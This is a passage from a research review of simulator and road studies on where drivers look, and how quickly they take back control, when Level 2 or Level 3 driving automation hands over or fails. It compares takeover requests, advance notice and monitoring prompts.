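Learning may also have carried over between drives. Someone who did the Variable drive first might have kept watching the road in the Fixed drive out of habit, or because they thought the same rule still applied. Varying the order spreads these effects across both conditions but doesn't remove them, and Merat and colleagues report no analysis of order.

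### Surprise or distraction?

The larger problem is that the drivers surprised by the Variable cut-out were also distracted. Their eyes had been off the road for at least ten seconds when the measurement began, so their low percent road centre at the start is a result of the design. Merat and colleagues partly accept this. They attribute the pattern in the first 15 to 20 seconds to the system having disengaged because drivers were looking away, which meant these drivers needed time to refocus.

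The later fall in attention to the road is harder to explain. Surprise may have unsettled the drivers. The effects of distraction may also outlast the first look at the road, because drivers who missed what the traffic was doing need to check the mirrors and neighbouring lanes. Looking at the mirrors lowers percent road centre, so some of the supposedly erratic gaze may have been careful driving.

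Louw and Merat's experiment offers a partial check. They put 60 drivers in the same simulator with Level 2 automation and varied how much of the road they could see for 90 seconds at a time. One group had a clear view, one had light fog, one had fog thick enough to hide the road, and one had thick fog with quiz questions displayed on it. Then the view cleared, a short tone sounded, and a symbol warned that the automation might not be able to cope. Gaze after the warning was similar in all four groups, including those who had been unable to see the traffic.

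This suggests that losing sight of the traffic does not by itself disturb gaze afterwards, at least when an alert calls the driver back. But the experiment did not test the kind of distraction that triggered the Leeds cut-outs in 2014. The quiz questions appeared on the road scene to keep drivers' heads and eyes up, so nobody had to look back from a phone or the passenger seat. All the groups heard the same alert, so the experiment could not show what happens without one.

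Blommer and colleagues compared the Fixed schedule with uninterrupted automation in a simulator, in a mode they call fully automated. Some drivers watched a video and others listened to the radio, and every drive ended with a surprise hazard in front of the car while the automation was on. Video watchers responded to the hazard faster if they had been on the schedule, but they had not looked at the road reliably more during automation and were no more likely to be looking forward when the hazard appeared. Radio listeners did equally well with or without the schedule.

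Regular handovers may therefore help distracted drivers without drawing their eyes to the road. So drivers in the Fixed drive of the 2014 experiment were not necessarily attentive when the six minutes ran out. The schedule's benefits also may not have come from predictability, because the hazard in Blommer and colleagues' experiment surprised everyone. Practice at taking over every seven minutes might have been enough to produce them.

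Blommer, Curry and colleagues (2017) analyzed the same data further in *Off-Road Glance Behavior, Response Time to a Forward Collision Hazard* and found no relationship between how long drivers had been looking away before a collision warning and how fast they responded. This is some evidence that distraction isn't the whole explanation, although they measured response time, not gaze. About 85% of glances away from the road in the scheduled condition lasted seven seconds or less, so a ten-second rule would have caught only the longest ones, which are probably also the most absorbing.

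Other differences between the 2014 drives could matter. The automation ran for exactly six minutes before the first timed ending, but the first cut-out could come as soon as ten seconds after the start or much later. Drivers may also have taken the cut-out as a reprimand. *Adaptive automation*, a simulator study, bears on the separate question of whether cutting out on a distracted driver is good design. Drivers who had to steer whenever they were distracted made larger maximum lane errors than drivers for whom the automation stepped in.

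### An experiment that would separate the causes

Drivers may or may not expect a disengagement, and they may or may not be looking at the road when it happens. The 2014 experiment covered at most three of these four combinations. In the Variable drive, drivers were looking away and presumably surprised. The Fixed drive included drivers who were looking at the road and possibly some who weren't. The experiment did not deliberately surprise drivers who were watching the road.

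The invented values in the table show why this matters. Suppose unsteadiness is the average change in percent road centre from one five-second slot to the next, and that it is 5 points for steady gaze and 12 for unsteady gaze.

| Cause of unsteady gaze | Expected, watching | Expected, looking away | Unexpected, watching | Unexpected, looking away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise alone | 5 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
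| Distraction alone | 5 | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| Surprise, but only in distracted drivers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

The last column is the same in every row. The Fixed drive is some mixture of the first two columns, so its score would normally be lower than the Variable drive's whichever explanation is true. The 2014 results therefore fit all three explanations, and only the two middle columns can distinguish between them.

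The automation would stop at the same place and after the same number of minutes for every driver. Half the drivers would hear a spoken countdown, which would give them the timing without drawing their eyes to the dashboard. The other half would know only that the automation could stop at some point. Within each half, some drivers would play a tablet game that paid for every correct answer up to the last second, and others would count the lorries ahead. All four groups would hear the same tone at disengagement, so that they would differ in whether they expected it and not in whether they noticed it. Each driver would also drive the same stretch manually for comparison, and the researchers would count looks at the mirrors separately from looks at the tablet.

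But holding gaze fixed has a drawback, because looking up is one of the main things a driver does on learning that a handover is coming. In the simulator study *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, drivers took about two seconds to look at the road after an alert, but mostly half a second or less if they had received a request to monitor the road 30 seconds earlier. A game that keeps their eyes down until the end removes this benefit. The two-by-two design would therefore measure what surprise does beyond its effect on where drivers are looking. Carmakers need to know the full effect, and to measure it the researchers would have to add two groups, one with the countdown and one without, who could look wherever they liked.

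The Leeds recordings could give a rough first answer without new driving. Some drivers in the Fixed drive were probably looking away when the six minutes ran out. If their gaze afterwards was as unsteady as it was after the cut-outs, distraction would be the likelier cause. If it was as steady as everyone else's, surprise would look more important. With 26 drivers, there may be too few of these cases to tell, and it would still be unclear whether the distracted drivers had expected the ending.

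A new experiment would need many more people because drivers watch for further disengagements after the first unannounced one, so each person can contribute to only one group. If drivers vary as much as they did in the Fixed drive, detecting an overall effect of surprise of 10 points in percent road centre with 80% power would take about 60 drivers in total. Detecting whether surprise does 10 points more harm to distracted drivers than to attentive ones would take about 240, roughly nine times as many as in the 2014 gaze curves.

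## Where do drivers look when automation fails?

In the 2014 Leeds drives, the automation was working properly when it switched off, and Merat and colleagues did not try to surprise drivers who were watching the road. Experiments in which the automation fails fill part of this gap, because the car leaves its lane or stops steering while some drivers are busy with a task and others are not. These experiments can show where drivers were looking when the failure began and where they looked afterwards. If a measurement combines time before and after the failure began, a driver who is slow to look up can get the same score as one whose gaze is widely scattered.

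### Visible causes bring the eyes back early

DeGuzman, Hopkins and Donmez (2020), in *Driver Takeover Performance and Monitoring Behavior with Driving Automation*, put 18 drivers in a Level 2 simulator and gave them a secondary task on a display. Each driver experienced one system-limit failure and one malfunction. Drivers spent 11.2% more of the time looking at the road and 12.7% less looking at the task before the system-limit failure than before the malfunction. In the system-limit failure, their hands also reached the wheel 0.62 s sooner and they took over 0.51 s sooner. The gaze figures are probably percentage points, since the increase for the road nearly equals the decrease for the task.

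*Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a master's thesis from the same Toronto laboratory, describes the drives. The car followed another vehicle along a rural road at 50 mph (80 km/h). At a junction, the lane keeping followed the painted edge line into a right-turn lane instead of going straight on. A road sign stood 184 m before the junction, about eight seconds away at that speed, and buildings stood out in an otherwise empty landscape. In the malfunction, the car veered off a straight road for no visible reason. The drivers had learned the system's limits in training, repeated them from memory, and already experienced one failure of each type.

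Before anything went wrong at the junction, a driver who glanced up from the task saw it, remembered that the lane keeping might not cope, and had a reason to keep looking. Before the malfunction, by contrast, a glance at the road showed nothing unusual, so the driver could go back to the task. The junction is a useful cue only for drivers who look up now and then, as these drivers did.

*Driver Gaze Behaviour Before Predictable and Unpredictable Automation Failures* (DeGuzman, Hopkins and Donmez, 2019), a slide presentation, reports an earlier analysis of 16 drivers from 30 seconds before the failure until the driver took over. The differences were smaller, at 7.7% for the road and 9.3% for the task. Averaging over such a long window understates a late change. If all the extra time looking at the road came in the eight seconds after the sign, the increase in those seconds must have been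 about 28 percentage points.

The measurement stops at the takeover, so it can't show whether gaze was steadier afterwards. It does show that drivers were looking in different places when the two kinds of failure happened. Comparing their gaze after the takeover would have the same problem as in 2014, because more of the surprised drivers would start out looking away.

Whether a failure is predictable also depends on the driver. Hopkins designed another failure, at a left-turn junction, to be predictable, but had to drop it from most of her analysis because trained drivers did not anticipate it. Ordinary owners know less. In a survey described in the webinar slides *Automated Vehicles* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2020), only 66% of 88 owners of cars with adaptive cruise control or lane keeping agreed that lane keeping has difficulty with faded or missing markings. A worn lane line probably doesn't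 warn many of the others that lane keeping might fail.

A visible cue does not always bring drivers' eyes to the road, either. DeGuzman and Donmez also describe a 2017 experiment by Dogan and colleagues in which the automation had a limit of 50 km/h, like the traffic jam assistant in the researchers' own 2014 study. It failed either at that speed, as the researchers had told drivers it would, or at 30 km/h. Drivers looked more at the speedometer as the car approached 50 km/h, but they took over no faster than at 30 km/h. A measure of how much drivers watched the road would have counted those looks as inattention, even though the drivers were anticipating the failure.

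### A request and a reliability display

Hopkins also tested whether a display could replace a missing cue on the road. Each of her 36 drivers drove with and without a display. For 19, it was a takeover request six seconds before the failure, with a beep and an orange symbol of hands on a steering wheel. The other 17 saw a stack of seven bars showing how reliable the automation was. The bars were already falling 26 seconds before each failure, and at six seconds they dropped below a marked threshold and set off the same beep.

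The table gives the share of drivers who put their hands on the wheel, or switched off the lane keeping, before the failure began.

| Group and condition | Hands on wheel, junction | Hands on wheel, malfunction | Took over, junction | Took over, malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request group, no display | 21% | 6% | 5% | 0% |
| Request group, with request | 95% | 100% | 37% | 41% |
| Reliability group, no display | 47% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
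| Reliability group, with display | 100% | 94% | 94% | 82% |

Without a display, drivers put their hands on the wheel 1.85 s sooner on average at the junction than at the malfunction, but takeover times did not differ significantly. Drivers who saw the junction coming got ready and then waited to see what the car would do. Hopkins thinks they could wait because they had learned in training that nobody would crash. Drivers also had to turn the wheel by more than 5° to switch off the lane keeping.

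Hopkins warns that comparing the reliability display with the takeover request is unfair, though the display seems far better. Its bars fell only before failures, so they gave the driver about 20 extra seconds and never raised a false alarm, whereas real displays would be less certain.

Her thesis reports taps on the task screen in the 30 seconds before each failure instead of gaze, because she had not yet analysed the eye-tracking data. Without a display, drivers tapped 36% less before the junction than before the malfunction. The request cut tapping before the malfunction by 26%, and the reliability display cut it by 40%. Neither made a significant difference before the junction, where drivers were already tapping less. If every driver had stopped tapping at the beep, six seconds before the failure, taps in the 30-second window would have fallen by about a fifth, which is close to the 26%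 cut. Tapping is only a rough guide to gaze, since a driver who has stopped may be looking at the reliability display.

DeGuzman, Kanaan and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover request (TOR) effects during different automated vehicle failures*, tracked the gaze of 19 drivers in a simulator from six seconds before the failure, when the request sounded, until the takeover. The request made drivers look at the road more before malfunctions, but not before system-limit failures, when they were probably already looking at it. It sped up the takeover in both cases, by 0.81 s according to DeGuzman and Donmez. In system-limit failures, the request may have confirmed what drivers suspected or signaled that it was time to act.

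These Toronto results should probably count as one experiment because the simulator, task and road match. The 2021 paper has as many drivers as Hopkins's request group, with the same average age of 27.5. The 2020 paper has 18 drivers, which is how many of Hopkins's 36 drivers would have driven without a display first. All her drivers were between 25 and 30 and had never used such automation. The results also vary with the analysis, since the advantage of having hands on the wheel at the junction was 1.85 s in the thesis and 0.62 s in the 2020 paper.

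### After a silent failure

Drivers in Toronto saw or felt the car swerve. *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019; NDRTs are non-driving tasks) used the Leeds simulator to test failures designed to be as hard to notice as possible. Thirty people drove at Level 2 on a motorway at 70 mph. Twelve times, the automation silently stopped steering and controlling speed. The only signs were a 0.2° shift of the steering wheel and a change in the dashboard display.

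Each person completed two drives of about 12 minutes, with six automation failures in each. In one drive they read aloud words on roadside signs, which kept their eyes on the road. In the other they also played a game on a touchscreen in the centre console, finding the upward arrow in a grid of 16 as often as possible. Written instructions said that the automation would fail "with no other warning" and that drivers did not need to look out for failures. Drivers therefore knew in both drives that failures would happen but not when, and the drives differed mainly in distraction.

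Drivers took back control after all 360 failures. They needed 2.18 s on average with the arrows game and 1.49 s without it. (The paper prints these means the other way round, but states that the game made drivers slower.) The car's centre crossed into another lane 50 times, 35 of them during the drive with the game.

The table shows the share of fixations on the road and on the dashboard area, which included the steering wheel and the driver's lap.

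| Drive | Road, 10 s before | Road, 2 s after | Dashboard, 10 s before | Dashboard, 2 s after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 75% | 64% | 19% | 33% |
| Signs and arrows game | 34% | 54% | 9% | 25% |

Drivers who had been watching the road looked at it less after the failure because they checked the dashboard to see whether the automation was still on. Drivers who had been playing looked at the road more because they had looked at it so little before. The gap between the drives shrank from 41 percentage points to 10 within two seconds. The attentive drivers took over sooner and stayed in lane more often, although the change in gaze alone would suggest that the failure made their gaze worse and the distracted drivers' gaze better.

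Louw and colleagues also counted how often gaze moved from one area to another in each two-second interval, from 10 seconds before the failure to 20 seconds after it. The average was 2.85 moves with the game and 2.26 without it. The number rose by a similar amount in both drives after the failure. It started to fall after six to eight seconds in the drive without the game and about two seconds later in the drive with it. Drivers differed more from one another with the game.

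This is some of the best evidence that a failure makes drivers' gaze less stable even when they are watching the road. However, the drivers had been told to switch the automation back on as soon as they had the car under control, so some of the extra eye movements were probably looks at the display to see whether it was back on. The statistical test also seems to have treated every failure as an independent observation (173 error degrees of freedom for 30 drivers), which would make the difference between the drives look more certain than it is.

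If surprise mattered most, its effects should fade as drivers learn to expect failures. Takeover times did shorten, from 2.21 s for the first failure of a given type in a drive to 1.57 s for the third, but an exploratory analysis found no difference in gaze between early and late failures. Louw and colleagues caution that the game's large effect may have hidden smaller effects.

### The drivers who crashed

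Drivers had nothing to hit in these failures, but an earlier experiment in the same simulator added a car that braked. In *Were they in the loop during automated driving?*, Louw, Madigan and colleagues (2017) studied 75 drivers using Level 2 automation, in five groups of 15. Four groups had the same conditions as the fog experiment by Louw and Merat (clear view, light fog, heavy fog, and heavy fog with a quiz), so the two papers probably share most of their drivers. The 2017 paper with Madigan analyses fixations rather than the spread of gaze. The fifth group had a clear view and repeated digits aloud from memory.

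These failures were not silent. Six times, a warning symbol again appeared when the fog or task ended, and drivers had to judge whether to step in. On the second and sixth occasions, the car ahead braked hard three seconds after the warning, leaving another three seconds before a collision, and drivers who did not take over crashed.

Drivers who had been doing the quiz or the digit task varied more in where they looked first. In the first second, the two heavy-fog groups also had a lower percent road centre than the other groups. After that, the groups did not differ reliably. One second is much shorter than the 40 seconds that Merat and colleagues reported, but the comparison between groups covered only three seconds, so it could not have detected later fluctuations.

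Nineteen of the 75 drivers crashed the first time the car ahead braked, and four crashed the second time. The number of crashes did not differ significantly between groups (p = .073), nor did it rise consistently with distraction. Seven drivers crashed after heavy fog alone, but only two after heavy fog with a quiz. With 15 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

The gaze of drivers who crashed did differ from that of the rest. Louw and colleagues calculated percent road centre for each second after the warning:

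- In the first two seconds, drivers who crashed made about half their fixations (51%) on the road centre. Drivers who avoided the crash scored 70.5% and then 84%.
- In the third second, just before the brake lights came on, drivers who crashed jumped to 97%, and the others fell back to 71.3%.
- After that, drivers who crashed stayed high for two more seconds and then dropped, and the others rose gradually.

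Louw and colleagues call the first pattern erratic and the second more stable. The second pattern also changes direction, going up, down and up again, so the two differ mainly in the size of the jump. The drivers who crashed did not act in time, even though they were looking straight at the car ahead just before it braked and for two seconds afterward.

Erratic gaze may have caused some of the crashes. A driver who spends the first two seconds looking elsewhere has less time to judge the gap to the car ahead, and may still be working out the situation when the brake lights come on.

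But the order of events also fits other explanations. Louw and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have been confused by what the automation was doing, or may have trusted it to brake. Either could have delayed both their eye and foot movements, without one delay causing the other. The late drop in percent road centre is even harder to count as a cause, because Louw and colleagues think it may reflect a last attempt to avoid the crash. Fog may also account for some of the difference in gaze between the groups. Nine of the 19 drivers who crashed had been in heavy fog, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not crash, and heavy fog by itself lowered percent road centre in the first second.

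The later braking event makes it unlikely that erratic gaze is a fixed habit of bad drivers. At least 15 of the 19 avoided a crash that time, and the gaze patterns of everyone who did so closely resembled those of the drivers who had avoided the first crash. The drivers had probably learned that the car ahead might brake, which could have steadied their gaze, sped up their response, or both.

Testing whether gaze affects crashes would require changing where drivers look. For half the drivers, chosen at random, the warning could come with a light that draws their eyes to the car ahead. If they crashed less often than the others, gaze would be part of the cause. The benefit would probably be only partial, because in a 2018 test-track study by Victor and colleagues, which Louw and colleagues cite, more than a quarter of drivers hit a stationary car or a garbage bag while looking at it.

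In 2017, Louw and colleagues recommended that cars direct drivers' attention to a hazard at least six seconds before a possible crash. Their experiment doesn't establish that figure, because every driver had about six seconds and a quarter of them crashed the first time. The researchers would have had to vary the time to find out how much is enough.

### Unannounced failures in 2026

Recent experiments use more realistic failures, in which the automation keeps driving but misses something on the road. They more often measure how drivers respond than where they look.

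In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) exposed 48 drivers in a Level 2 simulator to six silent failures each, for example when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. Some drivers saw coloured boxes on the windscreen around everything the system had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both, and some saw neither. When the system failed, the display showed no box around the pedestrian or a path running straight through them. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, and the path increased their trust most. The researchers measured awareness by questionnaire and also recorded brain and muscle activity. They did not analyse gaze, although a driver must already be looking through the windscreen to notice that a box is missing.

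Many such experiments also make failures so frequent that drivers come to expect them. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), simulated Level 2 automation steered towards a motorcycle in every automated trial, and the researchers had told drivers that it might cause collisions. They varied the positions of the vehicles, so a driver could expect a failure without knowing where it would come from. The danger of the situation may also influence takeovers more than whether the failure comes with an alert, as it did in a simulator project at Safe-D, an American road-safety research centre. Drivers in that project travelled in a platoon, a line of vehicles driving close together.

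Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, studied conditions closer to everyday use. Their 45 drivers, split between two studies, each made five 25-minute city trips in a Level 2 simulator over 9 to 13 days. In one study, the automation sometimes reached a limit and issued a takeover request four seconds before switching off. Both studies included failures without warning, during which the dashboard still showed the automation as active. Experience with the announced limits helped keep drivers monitoring the road and improved their interventions. The two studies had different drivers, though, so differences between the groups may explain some of this effect.

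Many responses to the unannounced failures were still critical, although a camera monitored the drivers' gaze and triggered a warning when they looked away for five seconds without a break, or for a total of ten seconds in any 30. These limits were stricter than the ten-second rule in the 2014 experiment, but drivers could still look away almost a third of the time without a warning. The automation can therefore fail silently when a driver has kept within the limits but has not looked at the road for nearly five seconds, or almost 70 metres at 50 km/h.

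## Does advance notice steady drivers' gaze?

A silent failure gives drivers no time to prepare, but a car can announce a handover at a motorway exit a minute ahead. If surprise makes drivers' gaze less steady, that notice should steady it. Several experiments have varied the length of the notice, the instructions it includes, or who chooses when the takeover happens. They usually measured gaze only before or only after the handover and rarely compared the two, so it is hard to tell whether notice makes drivers look around less or just earlier.

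### Five seconds against fifty

Pampel and colleagues compared 5 and 50 seconds of notice before Level 3 automation switched off, with 16 drivers in a Nottingham simulator. The car followed a slow motorway queue at 40 mph (64 km/h). Each person drove four times, once with and once without playing Tetris on a tablet for each length of notice. The takeover request came at a different point in each drive, so drivers could not learn when to expect it. They could not take over early, because the automation stayed on until the notice ran out. The traffic around the car cleared just before the automation stopped, and the researchers recorded the first minute of manual driving.

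After the long notice, drivers averaged 63.9 mph (103 km/h) over that minute, against 60.7 mph (98 km/h) after the short one (p = .004). This is a large effect, about 0.85 standard deviations of the within-driver differences, but it had mostly disappeared by the end of the minute. The game had no significant effect on speed (p = .678), and drivers who had been free to watch the queue also sped up later after the short notice, so the length of notice seems to have affected speed separately from distraction. Speeding up sooner isn't obviously safer, though. Drivers also received a request with either length of notice, so the experiment did not compare having a warning with having none.

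Gaze over the same minute did not differ significantly with the length of notice. The p-values were .107 for percent road centre, .329 for the average length of a fixation and .359 for the horizontal spread of gaze.

With 16 drivers, these results rule out only very large effects. A comparison of this kind has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations, which is about 10 percentage points if percent road centre varied as much as it did in the 2014 Leeds drives. Under that assumption, the result for percent road centre would be consistent with both no difference and a difference of about 12 points. In Leeds, the early gap of about 12 points between the two kinds of disengagement nearly disappeared in the average for the whole minute. The Nottingham experiment could easily have missed a brief disturbance like that.

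The researchers also tested whether percent road centre changed over the twelve five-second slots of the minute. The table gives the p-value for each combination of notice and task.

| Notice | Without game | With game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | .804 | .008 |
| 50 s | .653 | .889 |

Only the drivers who had short notice and were playing a game showed a change. They are the closest match to the drivers in the 2014 cut-outs, who were both surprised and looking away. The result holds after correction for four tests, and it fits the idea that surprise makes gaze less steady only in distracted drivers.

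The averaging alone could explain why only the five-second condition started low. Each value is averaged over a 20-second window, so the earliest ones probably include up to ten seconds from before the handover. Drivers with five seconds' notice may have spent half of those ten seconds on Tetris, while drivers with 50 seconds' notice had plenty of time to put the tablet down. There was also no significant change between neighbouring slots, so it isn't clear when in the minute gaze shifted.

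The set-up also gave drivers little to search for, because the mirrors were empty and the road ahead was simple once the queue had cleared. Pampel and colleagues suggest that drivers could manage such a road with well-practised scanning, whatever notice they had. The lane-keeping results were the opposite of what a simple account of distraction would predict. Drivers who had not played the game wandered more in the first ten seconds, and after the short notice they took up to 25 seconds to settle. They may have been turning the wheel to switch the automation off, which the set-up did not allow.

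### What drivers do with a minute

Hasegawa, Wu and Kihara (2024), in *Two-stage transition procedure reduces potential hazards on planned transitions in automated driving*, studied the period before the handover, whereas Pampel and colleagues analysed gaze after it. In a Level 3 simulator, they compared an ordinary takeover request with procedures that had an extra stage. One began with an alert that a request was coming. Another began with a preparation request for drivers to stop what they were doing, watch the traffic and keep both hands free for about a minute. A third added road signs to the preparation request.

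The preparation request shortened reaction times and reduced the number of failed lane changes after the takeover. Road signs improved the results further, but the bare alert did not help.

During the minute of preparation, drivers' gaze went from "busy and widespread" to "stable and centralised" over roughly 20 to 30 seconds. Hasegawa and colleagues interpret this as drivers building up awareness of the traffic. A narrowing gaze can also mean that a driver is preoccupied, but these drivers changed lanes better, which preoccupied drivers probably would not have done. However, the preparation request asked for several things at once, so having free hands may have helped as much as watching the road.

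In *Human Factors Research on the Transition from Automated to Manual driving*, slides from a Japanese government research institute, Sato describes a similar task. Thirty people played Tetris during simulated Level 3 driving until the car asked them to monitor the road. The takeover request followed 5, 10, 20 or 55 seconds later, and drivers then had to move into the lane for Tokyo. When drivers had about a minute, the share of their gaze on the road ahead rose for 5 to 20 seconds after the monitoring request, and then the shares for the road and the mirrors both held steady.

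With 55 seconds' notice, drivers' gaze on the road ahead had settled at about 70% before the takeover request, and they changed lanes successfully about as often as in manual driving. No shorter notice gave such good results. This slightly weakens the case for using steady gaze as a sign of readiness. If gaze settles within 20 seconds and this shows readiness, drivers with 20 seconds' notice should have done as well as those with 55. Drivers may have needed the extra time to plan the lane change, or some may have settled much later than average.

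An experiment without any driving suggests why drivers look around widely at first. Lu showed 34 people video clips of motorway-style traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars they had seen on a diagram. They judged the number of cars more accurately after longer clips, with the improvement levelling off between 7 and 12 seconds. They glanced at the mirrors less often as the clips got longer, perhaps because they first worked out the overall pattern of cars and then focused on particular cars.

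These participants also looked around widely at first and then narrowed their gaze, though they had not been playing a game and no automation had surprised them. People do some wide scanning of any traffic they have not seen before, so neither surprise nor distraction is needed to explain it after a handover. How long the scanning takes also depends on what drivers have to do with the information. In a second video experiment in Lu's thesis, 32 people had to choose a manoeuvre, and after 9 seconds of viewing they chose correctly in only 75% of the clips that contained a hazard.

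### Notice that drivers do not use

Hasegawa and colleagues' bare alert failed, which suggests that knowing about a handover is not enough. A driver who hears that a request is coming can carry on playing until it arrives. *Other activities during conditional automation* (2021), a literature review by the British transport research organisation TRL, found evidence that drivers use all the time available before taking full control, sometimes to finish what they were doing.

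*Exploring the Timing of Disengagement From Nondriving Related Tasks in Scheduled Takeovers* (2024) examined when drivers stop a non-driving task. In a simulator, participants received an early warning and then a takeover request as they approached a motorway exit. Those who stopped the task before the request drove as if they had never had one. Those who stopped between the request and the takeover took over later. Those who had not fully stopped by the time they were driving were also slower to take over, and they drove worse.

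Attention often lagged behind eyes and hands, so drivers in the last group could have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road while still thinking about the task. They would count as back in the loop on a gaze measure. But the early stoppers could be identified by gaze, because they looked away from the task more often and for longer during the early warning.

These drivers sorted themselves into groups, which limits what the comparison can prove. Someone who puts a game away at the first warning may be a more careful driver and might have taken over well without one. Hasegawa and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because the researchers chose the instruction in each notice. The two comparisons agree, which makes it more likely that stopping early itself helps.

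Advance notice can get drivers to put aside another task even without an instruction to do so. van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen (2017), in *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars*, had people do tasks on a phone while a simulated car drove itself. Some heard a warning sound well before the handover, about 20 seconds ahead according to Pampel and colleagues. These drivers looked at the road more before the handover and put the phone task aside earlier. This result doesn't necessarily contradict Hasegawa and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different outcomes. A sound can make drivers look up without making them look long enough, or at the right things, to change lanes well.

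Anticipating a handover can also fail to help drivers because they watch the wrong thing. In Dogan and colleagues' 2017 experiment, drivers at Level 2 used the time to look at the speedometer, which could show when the handover would come but little about the traffic.

The content of the notice may also help drivers who don't look up early. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested a request in three stages (information, warning and command) on 32 people approaching motorway exits at Level 3 in a simulator. The car gave the request through speech, moving graphics or both. Compared with a single request, the staged request got drivers' eyes on the road faster, shortened the takeover, raised their trust and lowered their mental workload. The gains were largest for women and for drivers who did nothing until the final command.

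That last finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that notice works only if drivers act on it. A driver who keeps playing until the command may still have heard that the exit is a kilometre away, and can plan the lane change without looking up. Late responders also have the most room to improve, since early responders already do well. The 32 drivers were split by sex and by response style, so the subgroups must be small, and the finding needs to be replicated before readers rely on it much.

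### A request to watch that may come to nothing

A car can also prompt drivers to watch the road when a takeover is possible but not certain. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested such monitoring requests in a simulator in Munich. Drivers played games on a tablet while the car drove itself at Level 3 through a town at 50 km/h. In one drive, the car prompted them to monitor the road 12 seconds before each zebra crossing. If pedestrians then stepped out, the car issued a takeover request 5 seconds before it would have hit them, and the automation switched off at the same moment. In another drive, the car gave only the takeover request.

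The researchers analysed driving data from 38 people and gaze data from 34. The table gives averages for the crossings where pedestrians stepped out, except for the time to look up, which is averaged over all monitoring requests.

| Measure | Monitoring request first | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road when the takeover request came | 61 of 68 cases | 15 of 67 cases |
| Time to look up after the first alert | 1.85 s | 1.76 s |
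| Hands on the wheel, relative to the takeover request | 0.38 s before | 2.64 s after |
| Start of braking after the takeover request | 1.86 s | 2.30 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |

Drivers looked up no faster after a monitoring request than after a takeover request, but they did so seven seconds earlier, in time to have their hands ready. The gain was large for getting hands on the wheel (about one standard deviation) and fairly large for braking (about 0.7 standard deviations). Drivers braked 0.44 seconds sooner, which is little compared with seven seconds of extra notice, but Lu and colleagues calculate that under hard braking it takes an extra 13 km/h off the car's speed.

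In the seven remaining cases, drivers had looked up when the monitoring request came but returned to the game before the takeover request. Longer notice gives drivers more time to do this. Between crossings, drivers looked at the road about 17% of the time in both drives, so the monitoring requests did not lead them to supervise the rest of the trip. The requests also rarely caused unnecessary braking, which happened once in 114 crossings without pedestrians.

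A third drive, always the last, showed that a steady gaze on the road does not mean a driver is ready to respond. The car asked drivers to monitor the road, pedestrians stepped out, and no takeover request followed. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. All three said afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request. The others braked after 2.37 seconds on average, compared with 1.82 seconds the second time they had faced pedestrians with a full set of warnings. Practice should have made them faster by then, but they had learned to respond to the request instead of to the pedestrians.

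Lu and colleagues measured where drivers looked, but not how steadily their gaze moved after they took over. On average, drivers' attention shifted from the road to the instruments after the crossing, with or without a monitoring request. The researchers think drivers may have been checking their speed or whether the automation was back on. If so, drivers still needed these checks after watching the road for seven seconds.

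### When drivers choose the moment

A handover is most predictable when the driver chooses its timing. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers take without time pressure. Twenty-six drivers in a Southampton simulator kept their hands and feet off the controls while the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. The researchers describe this as Level 3, although they told drivers that they remained responsible for safety. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and a symbol asked the driver to resume control or give it back, but only when it felt safe. Drivers read a magazine during automation in one drive and had no other task in another.

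The median takeover time was 4.6 seconds without the magazine and 6.1 seconds with it. Times varied widely, from 2.0 to 25.8 seconds without the magazine and from 3.2 to 21.0 seconds with it. In *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, the doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, Eriksson (2017) compares these times with those in 25 earlier papers. In those papers, requests came on average 6.4 seconds before a critical event, and drivers took about 3 seconds to respond. Drivers took longer when they could, but typically not much longer.

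The thesis's review also cites a 2016 study by Payre and colleagues, in which drivers took 4.3 seconds to take over when they had 2 seconds' notice. With 30 seconds' notice, they took 8.7 seconds on one occasion and 6.8 on another. That is less than a third of the available time, which does not fit TRL's description of drivers using every second. Perhaps drivers' timing depends on whether they have to give something up to take over early. A driver in the middle of a game has a reason to wait, but one who has been idle for half an hour may be glad of something to do.

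Takeover times in a simulator may not carry over to real roads. Eriksson repeated the experiment with 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on two English motorways in traffic, with a safety driver in the passenger seat. When drivers had no magazine to read, the median time to resume control was 3.1 seconds, about 1.5 seconds faster than in the simulator. The longest takeover took 15.4 seconds. The real danger probably made drivers respond faster. They also had extra training, and they could switch Autopilot off by moving the wheel, a pedal or a stalk, whereas drivers in the simulator used a touchscreen.

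Eriksson argues that the simulator is still valid in relative terms, citing a correlation of 0.97 between the simulator and road times. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the drivers were different people in each setting and the analysis sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest before comparing them. Two sorted lists with a similar spread will nearly always correlate strongly. The result shows that both settings produce many quick takeovers and a few very slow ones, but it doesn't show whether something that slows takeovers in one setting would also slow them in the other.

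Drivers who chose when to take over, and so could predict the handover, did not return to normal steering straight away either. Eriksson compared the first 20 seconds after each simulated takeover with ordinary manual driving. The cars held their lane position equally well, but drivers moved the steering wheel significantly more throughout that period, whether or not they had been reading. He takes this to mean that they had to work harder to stay in lane.

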